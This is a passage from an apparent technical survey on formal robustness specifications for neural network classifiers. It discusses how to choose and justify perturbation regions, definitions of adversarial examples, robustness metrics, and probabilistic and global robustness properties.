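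| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The typical radii all pass. The last two rows exclude a few very noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels. Identical images with different labels create contradictory requirements even at ε = 0, so a search for duplicates should come first.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) overstates the safety margin. It puts half the distance between classes at three to seven times the usual radius, but Yang and colleagues give that ratio for the full distance. For SVHN, half the distance is only 1.5 times the usual radius.

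Some researchers use larger radii that fail the check. At ε = 0.4, which several MNIST experiments use, the centres of the balls must be more than 0.8 apart, and at least one pair of training images is closer than that. Tramèr and colleagues cite attempts to train CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 32/255, which requires a distance of more than 0.251, but the smallest distance is 0.212.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a region is right. The smallest distance can only shrink as people collect more images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also notes that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to its own. The distance doesn't predict a trained network's robust accuracy either. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found different robust accuracies on variants of MNIST with equal distances between classes.

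The check also misses boundaries that run between the reference inputs. For the small classifier, take (1, 1.5) with label 1 and (1, 2.5) with label 2, which are 1 apart. With ε = 0.4 their balls don't overlap, but the first contains (0.6, 1.9), whose true class is 2.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such inputs in MNIST, where the true class of a changed image is whatever digit people see in it. For each of 100 test images, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits to find a close match, then altered the test image towards that match within the permitted distance. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

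| Permitted change | Success, automatic | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Maximum norm, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| Number of changed pixels | 55% | Not reported |

The successful changes in the last row altered about 26 pixels on average. A radius of 0.3 passes the distance check for MNIST, but about a fifth of the automatic attempts at that radius changed what people saw.

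They then tested a network proven to give the correct label throughout a ball of radius 0.4 around each of 87% of the MNIST test images. On the 100 automatically generated images at that radius, the network's labels matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but the property requires the network to label some images 3 when people see a 5.

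The researchers deliberately searched for class changes, so these percentages don't estimate how much of the ball has the wrong label. But class agreement covers every input in the ball, so one clear change of class is enough to make the property wrong for that image.

Training for too large a region can also make a network less likely to give the correct label when a perturbation changes an image's class. On the automatically generated images at ε = 0.4 that people now labelled differently, an ordinary network gave the new label 51% of the time, while five networks designed to resist perturbations did so between 8% and 27% of the time. Some of the five were designed for other norms, so not all were meant to withstand these changes.

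Yang and colleagues' conclusion that robustness and accuracy don't inherently conflict is compatible with these results, because they measure accuracy on images from the datasets. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and few are halfway between a 3 and a 5. Their nearest-class classifier can classify all of those images correctly and still label a 3 as a 3 after it has been altered enough that people start to see a 5. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the system will ever receive such an image, by accident or from an attacker.

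The problem also occurs with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. In another, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. That radius is about 0.098, just under the limit of 0.106 from the distance check.

### When the ball misses the inputs that matter

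A cautiously small radius leaves out inputs that the property should cover. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2023) gives the example of an MNIST test image of a 1 whose nearest training image is 0.5294 away in the maximum norm. The network misclassifies another image, only 0.2 away from that training image, as an 8. A ball around the training image that reached the test image would also contain the misclassified one, so class agreement would fail. The largest MNIST radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, which is less than the smallest distance between any two images of the same digit.

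Retraining the network wouldn't help. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image, so it lies in the ball of radius 0.5294 around every training image. A classifier would have to label it both a 1 and an 8, which is impossible.

This is a strong objection to verifying balls around training images and then claiming the network is safe on new ones. It is weaker against a system that verifies a ball around each new input as it arrives, as Leino and Fredrikson's networks do in a single evaluation. Such a check shows that the network's answer is stable near that input, but not that the answer is right, because nobody has labelled the input.

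### Regions defined by the network's own neurons

Geng and colleagues propose defining regions by which neurons are active instead of by distance. A ReLU neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive if it is zero. An activation pattern lists some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. The region consists of all inputs that match the pattern.

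Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, had already used such patterns as preconditions. In their example, the first layer of a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The pattern "first active, second inactive" describes the inputs with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The network outputs class 1 everywhere in this infinite wedge, so a single property covers inputs that are arbitrarily far apart.

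Geng and colleagues build a pattern for each digit from how often each unit is active on that digit's training images. With a threshold of 99%, the pattern requires a unit to be active if it is active on at least 99% of those images, and inactive if it is active on at most 1%. Lowering the threshold adds units to the pattern, so fewer inputs match. The table gives their counts, summed over all ten digits, for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

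| Threshold | Images that follow the pattern of their labelled digit | Matches with the pattern of another digit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 208 |
| 99% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 95% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 |

For digit 1 at the 99% threshold, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible image that follows the pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%, the figure given in the paper's abstract. Marabou also proved that no image can follow the 99% patterns of two different digits.

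A pattern can also limit which inputs in a ball the property covers. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST balls from the competition that were already known to contain counterexamples. Marabou found no counterexample that also followed the 99% pattern for any of the seven images at ε = 0.05, or for six of them at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it proved three of seven cases at ε = 0.12, using 90% patterns and checking only one wrong class per image. But the extra condition only removes the known counterexamples from the region, and an attacker can still submit them. The result helps a system that checks the pattern while it runs and refuses inputs that don't match. At the 99% threshold, such a system would withhold the guarantee from about a fifth of ordinary test images.

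Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, enlarge the regions by removing units that the proof doesn't need. Their basic method frees one unit at a time, uses the verifier to check whether the property still holds, and keeps the change if it does. Their example is the set of inputs for which an ACAS Xu network advises "weak left" in a head-on encounter. Balls around three reference points covered 4.2% of that area, while a pattern learned from the whole area covered 26.4%, and removing units raised the pattern's coverage to 32.4%. The method needs many calls to the verifier, so for VGG-19, a large image network, they could only estimate which units matter and could not prove the property.

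The main objection to activation patterns is that they make the specification depend partly on the network itself. Suppose the small classifier had hidden units that computed ReLU(2a − b) and ReLU(3a). Both are active exactly where the first logit exceeds the other two. The property "if both units are active, the top class is 1" would then hold for every input, even if class 1 were always the wrong answer. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this problem, warning that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting.

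Verifying a pattern proves that the network assigns every input the pattern covers to the corresponding class. Geng, Wang and colleagues write that such an input "provably belongs to the corresponding class", but the proof doesn't show that the network's classification is correct. One MNIST test image labelled 7 follows the 100% pattern for digit 1, and the network classifies it as a 1. Geng, Le and colleagues argue that labels like this one are mistaken, and they may well be right about some of their images. But if the network misclassified a genuine 7 in the same way, the pattern would cover that image too. People therefore still need to label the inputs that follow a pattern. Retraining the network changes the region the pattern covers, so the pattern must then be verified again.

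### Violations that an expert would reject

When a ball is too large, the verifier may also report counterexamples in which the network's new answer is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues call these false positives in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025) and try to identify them automatically. Because no expert can inspect thousands of images, they use a group of other classifiers instead, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label is acceptable for an image if at least three of the nine, or four of the thirteen, choose it. If no label gets that many votes, they lower the threshold. A counterexample counts as a false positive if the tested network's answer is among the acceptable labels.

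They ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on three networks per dataset, with about 1,000 images each and two radii for MNIST. Across all runs, they judged 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) to be false. The paper reports 6.9% and 1.95%, which match only the results for the first network in each table at ε = 0.03.

The manual check described earlier covered the counterexamples from those two runs, so it shows how accurate the classifiers were.

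| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False according to the classifiers | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, also false according to the manual check | 35 | 8 |
| False according to the manual check | 79 | 35 |

The classifiers found fewer than half of the false counterexamples on MNIST and fewer than a quarter on CIFAR-10, so they are a poor substitute for a person. Classifiers trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes.

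Afzal and colleagues then changed the property so that the network may answer with any label that the group accepts for the original image. This is a permitted-group property with a separate set of permitted labels for each image. On the first MNIST network, false counterexamples, again counted by manual inspection, fell from 79 to 22, but the number of proved images rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993. For most images with a false counterexample, the verifier must therefore have found another counterexample or run out of time. These results only weakly support their conclusion that verifiers reject models that experts would trust.

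The study examines only reported violations. In Tramèr and colleagues' examples, the true class changes but the network still satisfies the property, so no violation is reported and nobody reviews the image. Checking a region therefore also requires reviewing cases where the property was proved.

### Regions defined by what an input means

If the expected change has a simple cause, the region can be defined by that cause. Suppose the small classifier's inputs are readings from two light sensors, and brighter light multiplies both by the same factor k. The input (1, 1) then becomes (k, k). The first logit exceeds the second by k and the third by 3k, so class 1 has the largest logit for every positive k. This region extends much further from (1, 1) than the largest safe ball, whose radius is 1/3, and only k varies within it.

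The property can also cover rotations of an image. Turning a digit by a few degrees moves its edges, so some pixels can change from black to white, which is a distance of 1 in the maximum norm. A ball of radius 0.1 around the original image excludes such a rotated digit, but a region defined by angles from −5° to 5° includes it. Rotations are harder to encode than brightness changes, because adding the same amount to every pixel is a linear change, whereas a rotation is not linear in the angle. In both cases, the property still assumes that the change preserves the correct label. This is true of a 6 tilted slightly, but not of a 6 turned by 180°, which becomes a 9.

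A ball is an especially poor choice of region for text. A text classifier converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, only 10,000 points are valid at each position in a sentence, but a ball contains infinitely many. Almost none of the points in the ball correspond to a sentence, so a counterexample may not match any text a user could type, and a small ball may contain no sentence except the original.

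The alternative is to list the permitted sentences, for instance by allowing certain synonyms. If each word in a ten-word sentence has four synonyms, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sentences. Someone must still judge whether the replacements preserve the answer, since calling a hotel "cheap" may be less of a compliment than calling it "inexpensive".

### Simulators and learned descriptions

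A simulator can provide both the inputs and their correct answers. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020) define the property over every image g(s) that a simulator produces from settings s, such as the number and positions of pedestrians, instead of over all images near a photograph. Because the settings include the pedestrians' positions, the postcondition can require the network to detect them.

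Their experiment uses black-and-white grids in which white pixels are obstacles, and the network must raise an alert if any obstacle is in the lower half. A general-purpose solver proved that the network never misses such an obstacle on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7, taking 0.04, 30 and 434 seconds respectively. They count 19,650 possible images for the largest grid, few enough to test one by one, so the experiment mainly illustrates the form of the property. A realistic simulator would have to become part of the formula, which they leave to future work. Such a proof would also cover only pedestrians as the simulator draws them, so separate evidence would be needed that the simulator's images are realistic and varied enough.

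Another option is to learn the precondition from examples. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that computes where a car should drive next from a camera image. They wanted to show that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels, so they trained a second, small network to recognise it from human labels. This second network takes its input from a late layer of the main network, so the verifier only has to analyse the main network's last few layers.

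Allowing every possible pixel value led to counterexamples that looked nothing like a road, and experts rejected them. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited the late-layer values to ranges observed in the training data, and proposed a monitor that warns when a value leaves its range while the car is driving. With these limits they proved that the network's suggested direction is never far left on a right-hand bend, but they could not prove that it is never straight ahead.

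The proof depends on the small network's accuracy. If γ is the probability that an input shows a right-hand bend that the small network misses, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the small network did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded that information. As with activation patterns, the region depends on the main network's features, but here people supply the labels that define the condition.

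### A procedure for choosing and justifying a region

These results suggest the following steps. All but the last should come before the verifier runs, so that users aren't tempted to shrink the region until the proof succeeds.

1. **Describe the change in the terms of the task.** This might be sensor noise of a measured size, a tilt of up to 5°, or an attacker who can alter a patch of a sign. Choose the norm or the type of region that fits this description. Record the measurements or assumptions behind it.
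2. **Select and clean the reference inputs.** Look for duplicates with conflicting labels and for images that people can't label reliably. Record where the inputs came from, how many there are, and which ones you removed and why.
3. **Find the limits on the radius.** The expected change sets the lower limit. Half the smallest distance between differently labelled reference inputs sets an upper limit. Record both, along with the closest pairs. If the lower limit is above the upper one, use a different type of region or allow more than one answer for the conflicting inputs.
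4. **Try to change the true class inside the region.** Use a program and manual editing, since handmade changes succeeded more than twice as often on MNIST at ε = 0.4. Ask several people who haven't seen the original labels to judge the results. Record the number of attempts, the number of successes and the level of agreement that counted as a success. For MNIST, this step rules out ε = 0.3 even though step 3 permits it.
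5. **Measure how many new inputs the region covers.** Use data that played no part in choosing the region. Record the share covered and what the system does with the rest. For a learned region, also record its error rate and the exact version of the network to which it belongs.
6. **Review the verifier's results.** Have people inspect a sample of the counterexamples, and test some of the proved regions again for changes in the true class. If the region turns out to be wrong, record the reason for changing it, keep the earlier results and repeat the checks on fresh reference inputs.

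## Matching the property to a definition of adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier go wrong. It is a counterexample to a robustness specification because the change stays within the permitted limits, so the input meets the precondition, but the output violates the postcondition. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) expresses robustness as the implication that if two inputs are close enough, their outputs are equal, and treats adversarial examples as violations of it.

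Each definition of an adversarial example determines a specification that a robust network must meet. The definitions differ in which input changes they allow and what they count as a failure, so two networks described as "adversarially robust" may satisfy different properties.

### The three parts of an attack

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe an attack on a reference input x as a search for an input x* that meets three conditions:

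1. **Admissibility.** x* belongs to a set of permitted inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. **Distance.** x* is close enough to x under a stated measure.
3. **Target behaviour.** The network's output at x* is what the attacker wants.

The network fails at x if some x* meets all three conditions. In the matching specification, the precondition is that x* meets the admissibility and distance conditions, and the postcondition is that the attacker's target behaviour does not occur.

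Whether class agreement holds can depend on which inputs are admissible. Around (1, 1), class agreement for the small classifier fails at ε = 1/3 in the maximum norm, because classes 1 and 2 tie at (2/3, 4/3). If b comes from a sensor whose readings never exceed 1.2, the point (2/3, 4/3) cannot occur. The two classes then tie only when a falls to 0.6, so the limit on ε rises to 0.4.

The table places common attacks in this scheme.

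| Attack | Succeeds if | Property that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted at class t | t is the top class at x* | Forbidden class: t is never the top class |
| Untargeted | The top class at x* differs from the one at x | Class agreement |
| Loss-based | The loss at x* is at least β | The confidence in the true class stays above e^(−β) |
| Transformation of the input, such as a brightness change | The transformed input gets a different class | Class agreement over all permitted transformations |
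| Targeted, averaged over random transformations | The average log-confidence in t reaches β | That average stays below β for every permitted x* |

An untargeted attack is easier than a targeted one because it can succeed with any wrong class. Around (1, 1), an attacker needs a perturbation of 1/3 to make class 2 tie with class 1, but a perturbation larger than 1 to make class 3 the predicted class.

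Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, which for classifiers is usually −ln p, where p is the confidence in the true class. A loss of at least β therefore means a confidence of at most e^(−β). With β = ln 2, or about 0.69, the attack succeeds once the confidence falls to 50%. At (0.7, 1.3) the small classifier's confidence in class 1 is 49.3%, so a loss-based attack with this β succeeds at ε = 0.3, although class 1 still has the highest confidence.

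In attacks that average over transformations, the attacker looks for a single image or object that fools the network after many random rotations, shifts or changes of viewpoint. The matching property concerns an average over many runs of the network, so a condition on one output can't express it. Dreossi and colleagues also include attacks on a whole system, in which the attacker changes a simulated scene and succeeds only if the system violates its specification, so a harmless misclassification doesn't count as a success.

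The paper's summary table wrongly lists a 2014 attack by Goodfellow and colleagues as targeted, while the text correctly calls it untargeted. The text also gives f(x*) = f(x) for every x* as the attacker's target behaviour for verification, but this is the property to prove. The attacker wants an x* for which f(x*) ≠ f(x).

None of these properties depends on what the attacker knows. Some attackers can use the network's weights, while others can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. This difference affects how easily an attacker can find a counterexample but not whether one exists, so a proof that the property holds covers both kinds of attacker.

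Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, can be adapted to specifications that don't involve small perturbations. PGD repeatedly moves an input in the direction that raises the loss, and brings it back whenever it leaves the ball of allowed perturbations. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) replace the ball with any region defined by lower and upper limits on each input variable, and the loss with a penalty computed from a logical postcondition. This makes it possible to search for violations of requirements like those for ACAS Xu, where an aircraft may be anywhere within stated ranges of distance and angle.

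### A changed answer or a wrong answer

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers had compared the prediction at the perturbed input with three different things. Let h(x) be the classifier's prediction and c(x) the true class. An attack that changes x to x* may count as successful if:

- **the prediction changes**, h(x*) ≠ h(x);
- **the prediction differs from the original label**, h(x*) ≠ c(x);
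- **the prediction is wrong for the perturbed input**, h(x*) ≠ c(x*).

All three agree if the classifier is right at x and the perturbation preserves the true class. If the perturbation preserves the true class but the classifier may be wrong at x, only the last two are guaranteed to agree.

To see them disagree, suppose the true class is 2 when b exceeds 1.5a and 1 otherwise. The small classifier switches from class 1 to class 2 only when b exceeds 2a, so it is wrong when b is between 1.5a and 2a.

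| Change to the input | Prediction | True class | Prediction changes | Differs from original label | Wrong for perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.7) to (0.85, 1.8) | 1, then 2 | 2, then 2 | Yes | No | No |
| (1, 1.7) to (1.1, 1.6) | 1, then 1 | 2, then 1 | No | Yes | No |
| (1, 1) to (0.8, 1.3) | 1, then 1 | 1, then 2 | No | No | Yes |

Each change is a successful attack under exactly one definition. Moving from (1, 1.7) to (0.85, 1.8) corrects the classifier's mistake, but it still counts as a successful attack under the definition that only requires the prediction to change.

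The choice of definition also affects what a proof of class agreement establishes. Around (1, 1), the classifier satisfies class agreement for every ε below 1/3, whether the required class is its own prediction or the true label of (1, 1). But once ε exceeds 0.2, the ball contains inputs of class 2 that the classifier still assigns to class 1.

Diochnos and colleagues show how much the definitions can disagree for rules over strings of bits. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when five particular bits are all 1, but the classifier has learned a rule that requires those five and 95 others to be 1. On a random string, the classifier almost always answers "no", and changing its answer takes about 50 bit flips on average. Making its answer wrong takes only about 2.5, because setting the five relevant bits to 1 changes the correct answer to "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". Learning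 algorithms can produce such rules, so a classifier may look very robust by the prediction-change definition even though it is easy to push into error.

They recommend the definition based on errors at the perturbed input. Under it, a classifier that is always right has no adversarial examples, whereas the other definitions can count a correct change of answer at a real class boundary as one. But a classifier that is rarely wrong can still have many. For uniformly random strings of n bits, they prove that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, an adversary can turn half of all strings into errors by flipping at most about 1.17√n bits in each. For 10,000-bit strings, that is 117 bits. The result doesn't carry over directly to images, which are far from uniformly random.

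Their definition is the right goal, but it is seldom usable as a specification because it needs a formula for the true class, which most tasks lack. In practice, one can instead prove that the classifier agrees with the original label across the ball, and argue separately that the true class stays the same there.

### From a yes-or-no property to a score

A local property either holds or fails at one reference input, while comparisons of networks usually report a percentage. Casadio and colleagues distinguish whether a property holds, how easily an attacker can find a violation and how often an ordinary user would meet one. These lead to different measures:

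- **Proved share:** the share of reference inputs for which a verifier proves the property.
- **Attack-survival share:** the share for which a given attack finds no violation.
- **Sampling share:** the share of random perturbations in each ball that comply with the postcondition, averaged over the reference inputs.

The proved share can't exceed the attack-survival share for the same network, property and reference inputs. If a verifier has correctly proved the property at an input, the ball contains no violation for an attack to find, so that input also survives the attack. Other inputs may survive without a proof. The proved share also can't exceed the sampling share, because every random perturbation of a proved input complies.

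The share of inputs for which the property is true lies between the share for which a verifier proves it and the share on which an attack fails. If a verifier proves the property for 60 of 100 images and an attack fails on 75, the true figure is between 60% and 75%. The 15 images on which the attack fails but the verifier finds no proof are undecided, either because the verifier ran out of time or because the attack was too weak.

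Measured robustness can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, attacked a ResNet18 image network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255 per brightness value. Of the images it had originally classified correctly, the network still classified 3.1% correctly after three steps of PGD, 0.05% after ten steps, and none after AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that ranking networks by how often attacks fail may not give the same order as ranking them by actual robustness.

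Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that the classifier is right at a random input and keeps the same answer throughout the ball of radius ε around that input. At ε = 0, this equals ordinary accuracy. On a given test set, proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks give an upper bound, so anyone reporting a figure should state which method produced it.

A robustness score should also be reported with its denominator. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of correctly classified images, so their scores leave out images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation. By this count, the ResNet18 keeps the correct label under 97.2% of uniformly random perturbations. It classifies only 87.7% of the original images correctly, so the score is about 85.3% as a share of all images.

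A certified radius is a distance from one input within which a method guarantees that the prediction stays the same. A verifier takes a given radius and tries to prove the property, while a certification method computes a radius for which the property holds. The certified radius may be much smaller than the actual distance at which the prediction first changes, as it was for the Lipschitz test on the small classifier.

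Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier that runs the underlying network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The certified radius depends on the probabilities of the two leading classes, which the method estimates from samples. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses a low estimate for the winner and a high one for the runner-up, which makes the radius conservative. The guarantee still holds only with a stated level of confidence, and it covers the vote, not a single run of the network.

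Averaging the radii over a test set can hide losses. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) compares a basic training method with a modified one:

| Training | Average radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.486 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% |
| Modified | 0.564 | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% |

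The average rises by 16%, but certified accuracy at radius 0 falls by almost five points. Someone who expects only tiny perturbations might prefer the basic method, so a report should give the accuracy at each relevant radius.

### Why random sampling misleads

When Casadio and colleagues sampled random perturbations, they found 100% compliance with the distance bound and over 98% with the probability threshold. But the verifier proved the distance bound on at most 65.8% of images for the six networks trained without the Lipschitz penalty, and on at least 97% for the two trained with it.

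These figures don't measure the difference between sampling and verification on one network. The verified networks had 30 units in their first layer, while those in the attack experiments had 100, and Casadio and colleagues don't report which networks they sampled. The verification also left out the probability threshold.

Wang and colleagues ran a comparison on the same networks, using attacks instead of proofs. The table shows results for the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, counting only images it initially classified correctly.

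| Largest change per brightness value | Random perturbations that keep the label | Images that survive ten steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 97.3% | 0.05% |

Random sampling misses violations because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. If a network's lead for the correct class depends on 784 pixels, each with weight w, an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction reduces the lead by 784wε. If each pixel instead changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the lead typically moves by only about 16wε. When the lead is 392wε, half of what the attacker can remove, the attack succeeds, but the chance that a random perturbation does so is less than one in 10⁴².

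Violations can be hard to find by random sampling, even with two inputs. In the square around (1, 1) with ε = 0.4, the small classifier outputs class 2 in a triangle that covers 1.56% of the area. Ten random samples miss the triangle about 85% of the time.

### Tolerating a small share of violations

Probabilistic robustness permits violations as long as they are rare. For a reference input x with true class c, a distribution ω of perturbations and a tolerance ρ, it requires that

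P(the top class at x + u is c) ≥ 1 − ρ, for a perturbation u drawn at random from ω.

For uniform noise in the square of radius 0.4 around (1, 1), the small classifier satisfies this property with ρ = 2% but not with ρ = 1%. Even with ρ = 0, the property is slightly weaker than class agreement. For example, at ε = 1/3 the only violation of class agreement is a tie at one corner of the square, and random noise has zero probability of landing exactly there.

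Recent papers credit probabilistic robustness to Webb and colleagues. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) counts a violation whenever another class's logit equals or exceeds that of the true class. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) calls a perturbed image adversarial if its prediction differs from the true label, but describes probabilistic robustness as the chance that the prediction stays unchanged. The second paper's two criteria match only when the network classifies the original image correctly.

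In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) use the same name for a property of random pairs of inputs. Given that two inputs from the real-world distribution are close together, the distance between their outputs must, with high probability, be at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. They intend it for settings without an attacker, where a violation at a very unlikely input may be acceptable.

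Probabilistic robustness suits sensor noise if engineers have measured the noise and can say what failure rate is acceptable. That rate has to take into account how often the system runs. At a failure rate of 1.56%, a classifier that processes 30 camera images a second would fail about every two seconds if the noise in each image were independent.

It doesn't suit an adversary, who can search for the rare violations directly. Wang and colleagues suggest that it also covers unsophisticated attackers who try random noise, but whether it does depends on how many attempts they make. At the same failure rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

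Probabilistic robustness is a weaker requirement than worst-case robustness, which gives it advantages in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily many training examples and reduce ordinary accuracy. For some classes of problems, probabilistic robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning and barely reduces accuracy, even when ρ is very small.

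Testing can also provide evidence for the property without a verifier. If 1,000 independent random perturbations of one input produce no violation, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such perturbations violate the postcondition. This conclusion applies only to that input and to the distribution from which the perturbations were drawn.

*Get Global Guarantees* argues that probabilistic robustness is hard to interpret, because a network's overall score combines a probability over inputs with one over perturbations. An average of 97% might mean that every image withstands 97% of perturbations, or that 97% of images withstand all of them and the rest withstand none. Reporting the share of images that meet a stated tolerance avoids this ambiguity.

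A harder problem is that engineers often don't know the distribution of the noise. Wang and colleagues propose taking the lowest score over a whole set of distributions. They prove that this minimum is at least the worst-case score and at most the score for any one distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that put all their weight on a single perturbation chosen for each image, the minimum equals the worst-case score.

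Their method searches for the most harmful distribution by training a model that generates noise. For the ResNet18 at 16/255, the estimate was 73.3% when the noise had to be independent of the image and 84.2% when it could depend on the image. Allowing dependence can't raise the true minimum, because independent noise is still permitted, so the search must have missed more harmful distributions in the second case. Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, which is true compared with uniform noise, but it is not a guaranteed lower bound.

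### What common claims support

The table assumes that each claim also names the norm, the radius and any restrictions on the permitted inputs.

| Claim | Property it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Verified robust at this input" | Every input in the ball gets the class predicted at the reference input | Whether that class is correct |
| "80% verified-robust accuracy" | For 80% of the test inputs, every input in the ball gets the reference input's true label | Whether that label is correct throughout the ball |
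| "80% robust accuracy under PGD" | For 80% of the test inputs, the network is right and this attack found no misclassification in the ball | Whether a stronger attack would find one |
| "Certified radius of 0.5" | Every input within 0.5 gets the class predicted at the reference input | Whether that class is correct and, for randomised smoothing, a small chance that the certificate is invalid |
| "Average certified radius of 0.5" | The radii guaranteed for the test inputs average 0.5 | How many inputs have a guarantee at any particular radius |
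| "No targeted attack can produce class t" | Class t is never the top class in the ball | Changes to any other class |
| "The loss stays below β for every perturbation" | The confidence in the true class stays above e^(−β) throughout the ball | Class changes, if β is greater than ln 2 |
| "99% robust to random noise" | On average over the test inputs, about 99% of perturbations from the stated distribution keep the label | How failures are spread across inputs, and any deliberate attack |
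| "Probabilistically robust with a tolerance of 1%" | At the reference input, a random perturbation from the stated distribution violates the postcondition with a probability of at most 1% | Where the violations are and how easily an attacker can find them |
| "No errors near this input" | Every input in the ball gets its own true class | Nothing within the ball, but the proof needs a rule for the true class or evidence that it stays constant |

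## Extending the property to every pair of nearby inputs

A local property constrains the network only near one reference input. Maximum-norm balls of radius 0.1 around all 10,000 MNIST test images fill less than one part in 10⁵⁴³ of the space of possible images. Most of that space is noise that no camera would produce, so the figure overstates the problem, but new images of digits can also fall outside the balls. The MNIST test image of a 1 mentioned earlier is 0.53 from the nearest training image.

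A global property covers the whole input domain, such as every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain why global robustness has to compare two runs of the network. In a local property, the reference input fixes the required class, so one other input with a different class is a counterexample. A global property has no reference input, so a counterexample needs two inputs. For example, the small classifier assigns class 1 to (1, 1.9) and class 2 to (1, 2.1), which together violate the requirement that inputs within 0.2 of each other get the same class.

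### Why global class agreement allows only one class

The obvious global version of class agreement requires that

for every x and x′ in the domain with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, the top class at x equals the top class at x′.

If every input has a single top class and the domain is connected, only a classifier that assigns the same class to every input can satisfy the property, however small ε is. In a box-shaped domain, the straight line between any two inputs can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The property requires the two ends of each step to have the same class, so the two inputs must have the same class too. In other connected domains, the path may have to bend, but a chain of short steps still connects any two inputs.

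For the small classifier with ε = 0.1, twenty steps lead from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The top class is 1 at the start and 2 at the end, so it must change along the way. At (1, 2), the logits are (5, 5, 2), so classes 1 and 2 tie. If ties go to the lowest-numbered class, the top class changes between (1, 2) and (1, 2.1). For MNIST, ten steps of 0.1 can turn any image into any other, because no pixel has to change by more than 1. Every digit classifier that assigns different classes to two images therefore violates the property at ε = 0.1.

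The argument fails if the domain consists of pieces more than ε apart. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, by Athavale and colleagues, describes two earlier methods that split the domain by categorical inputs, such as a person's occupation. Both methods compare only inputs in the same piece. The class can then change from one occupation to another, but within an occupation it can't depend on a continuous input such as income.

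### Using ties to separate the classes

Allowing ties also avoids the collapse, if two inputs count as agreeing whenever they share at least one top class. The small classifier still fails this version of the property for every positive ε. The inputs (1, 2 − ε/2) and (1, 2 + ε/2) are ε apart, but class 1 leads by ε/2 at the first and class 2 leads by ε/2 at the second, so they share no top class.

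A network can satisfy the relaxed property by producing ties across a whole strip between two classes. Take a network with one input x and two logits,

(ReLU(−x), ReLU(x − w)).

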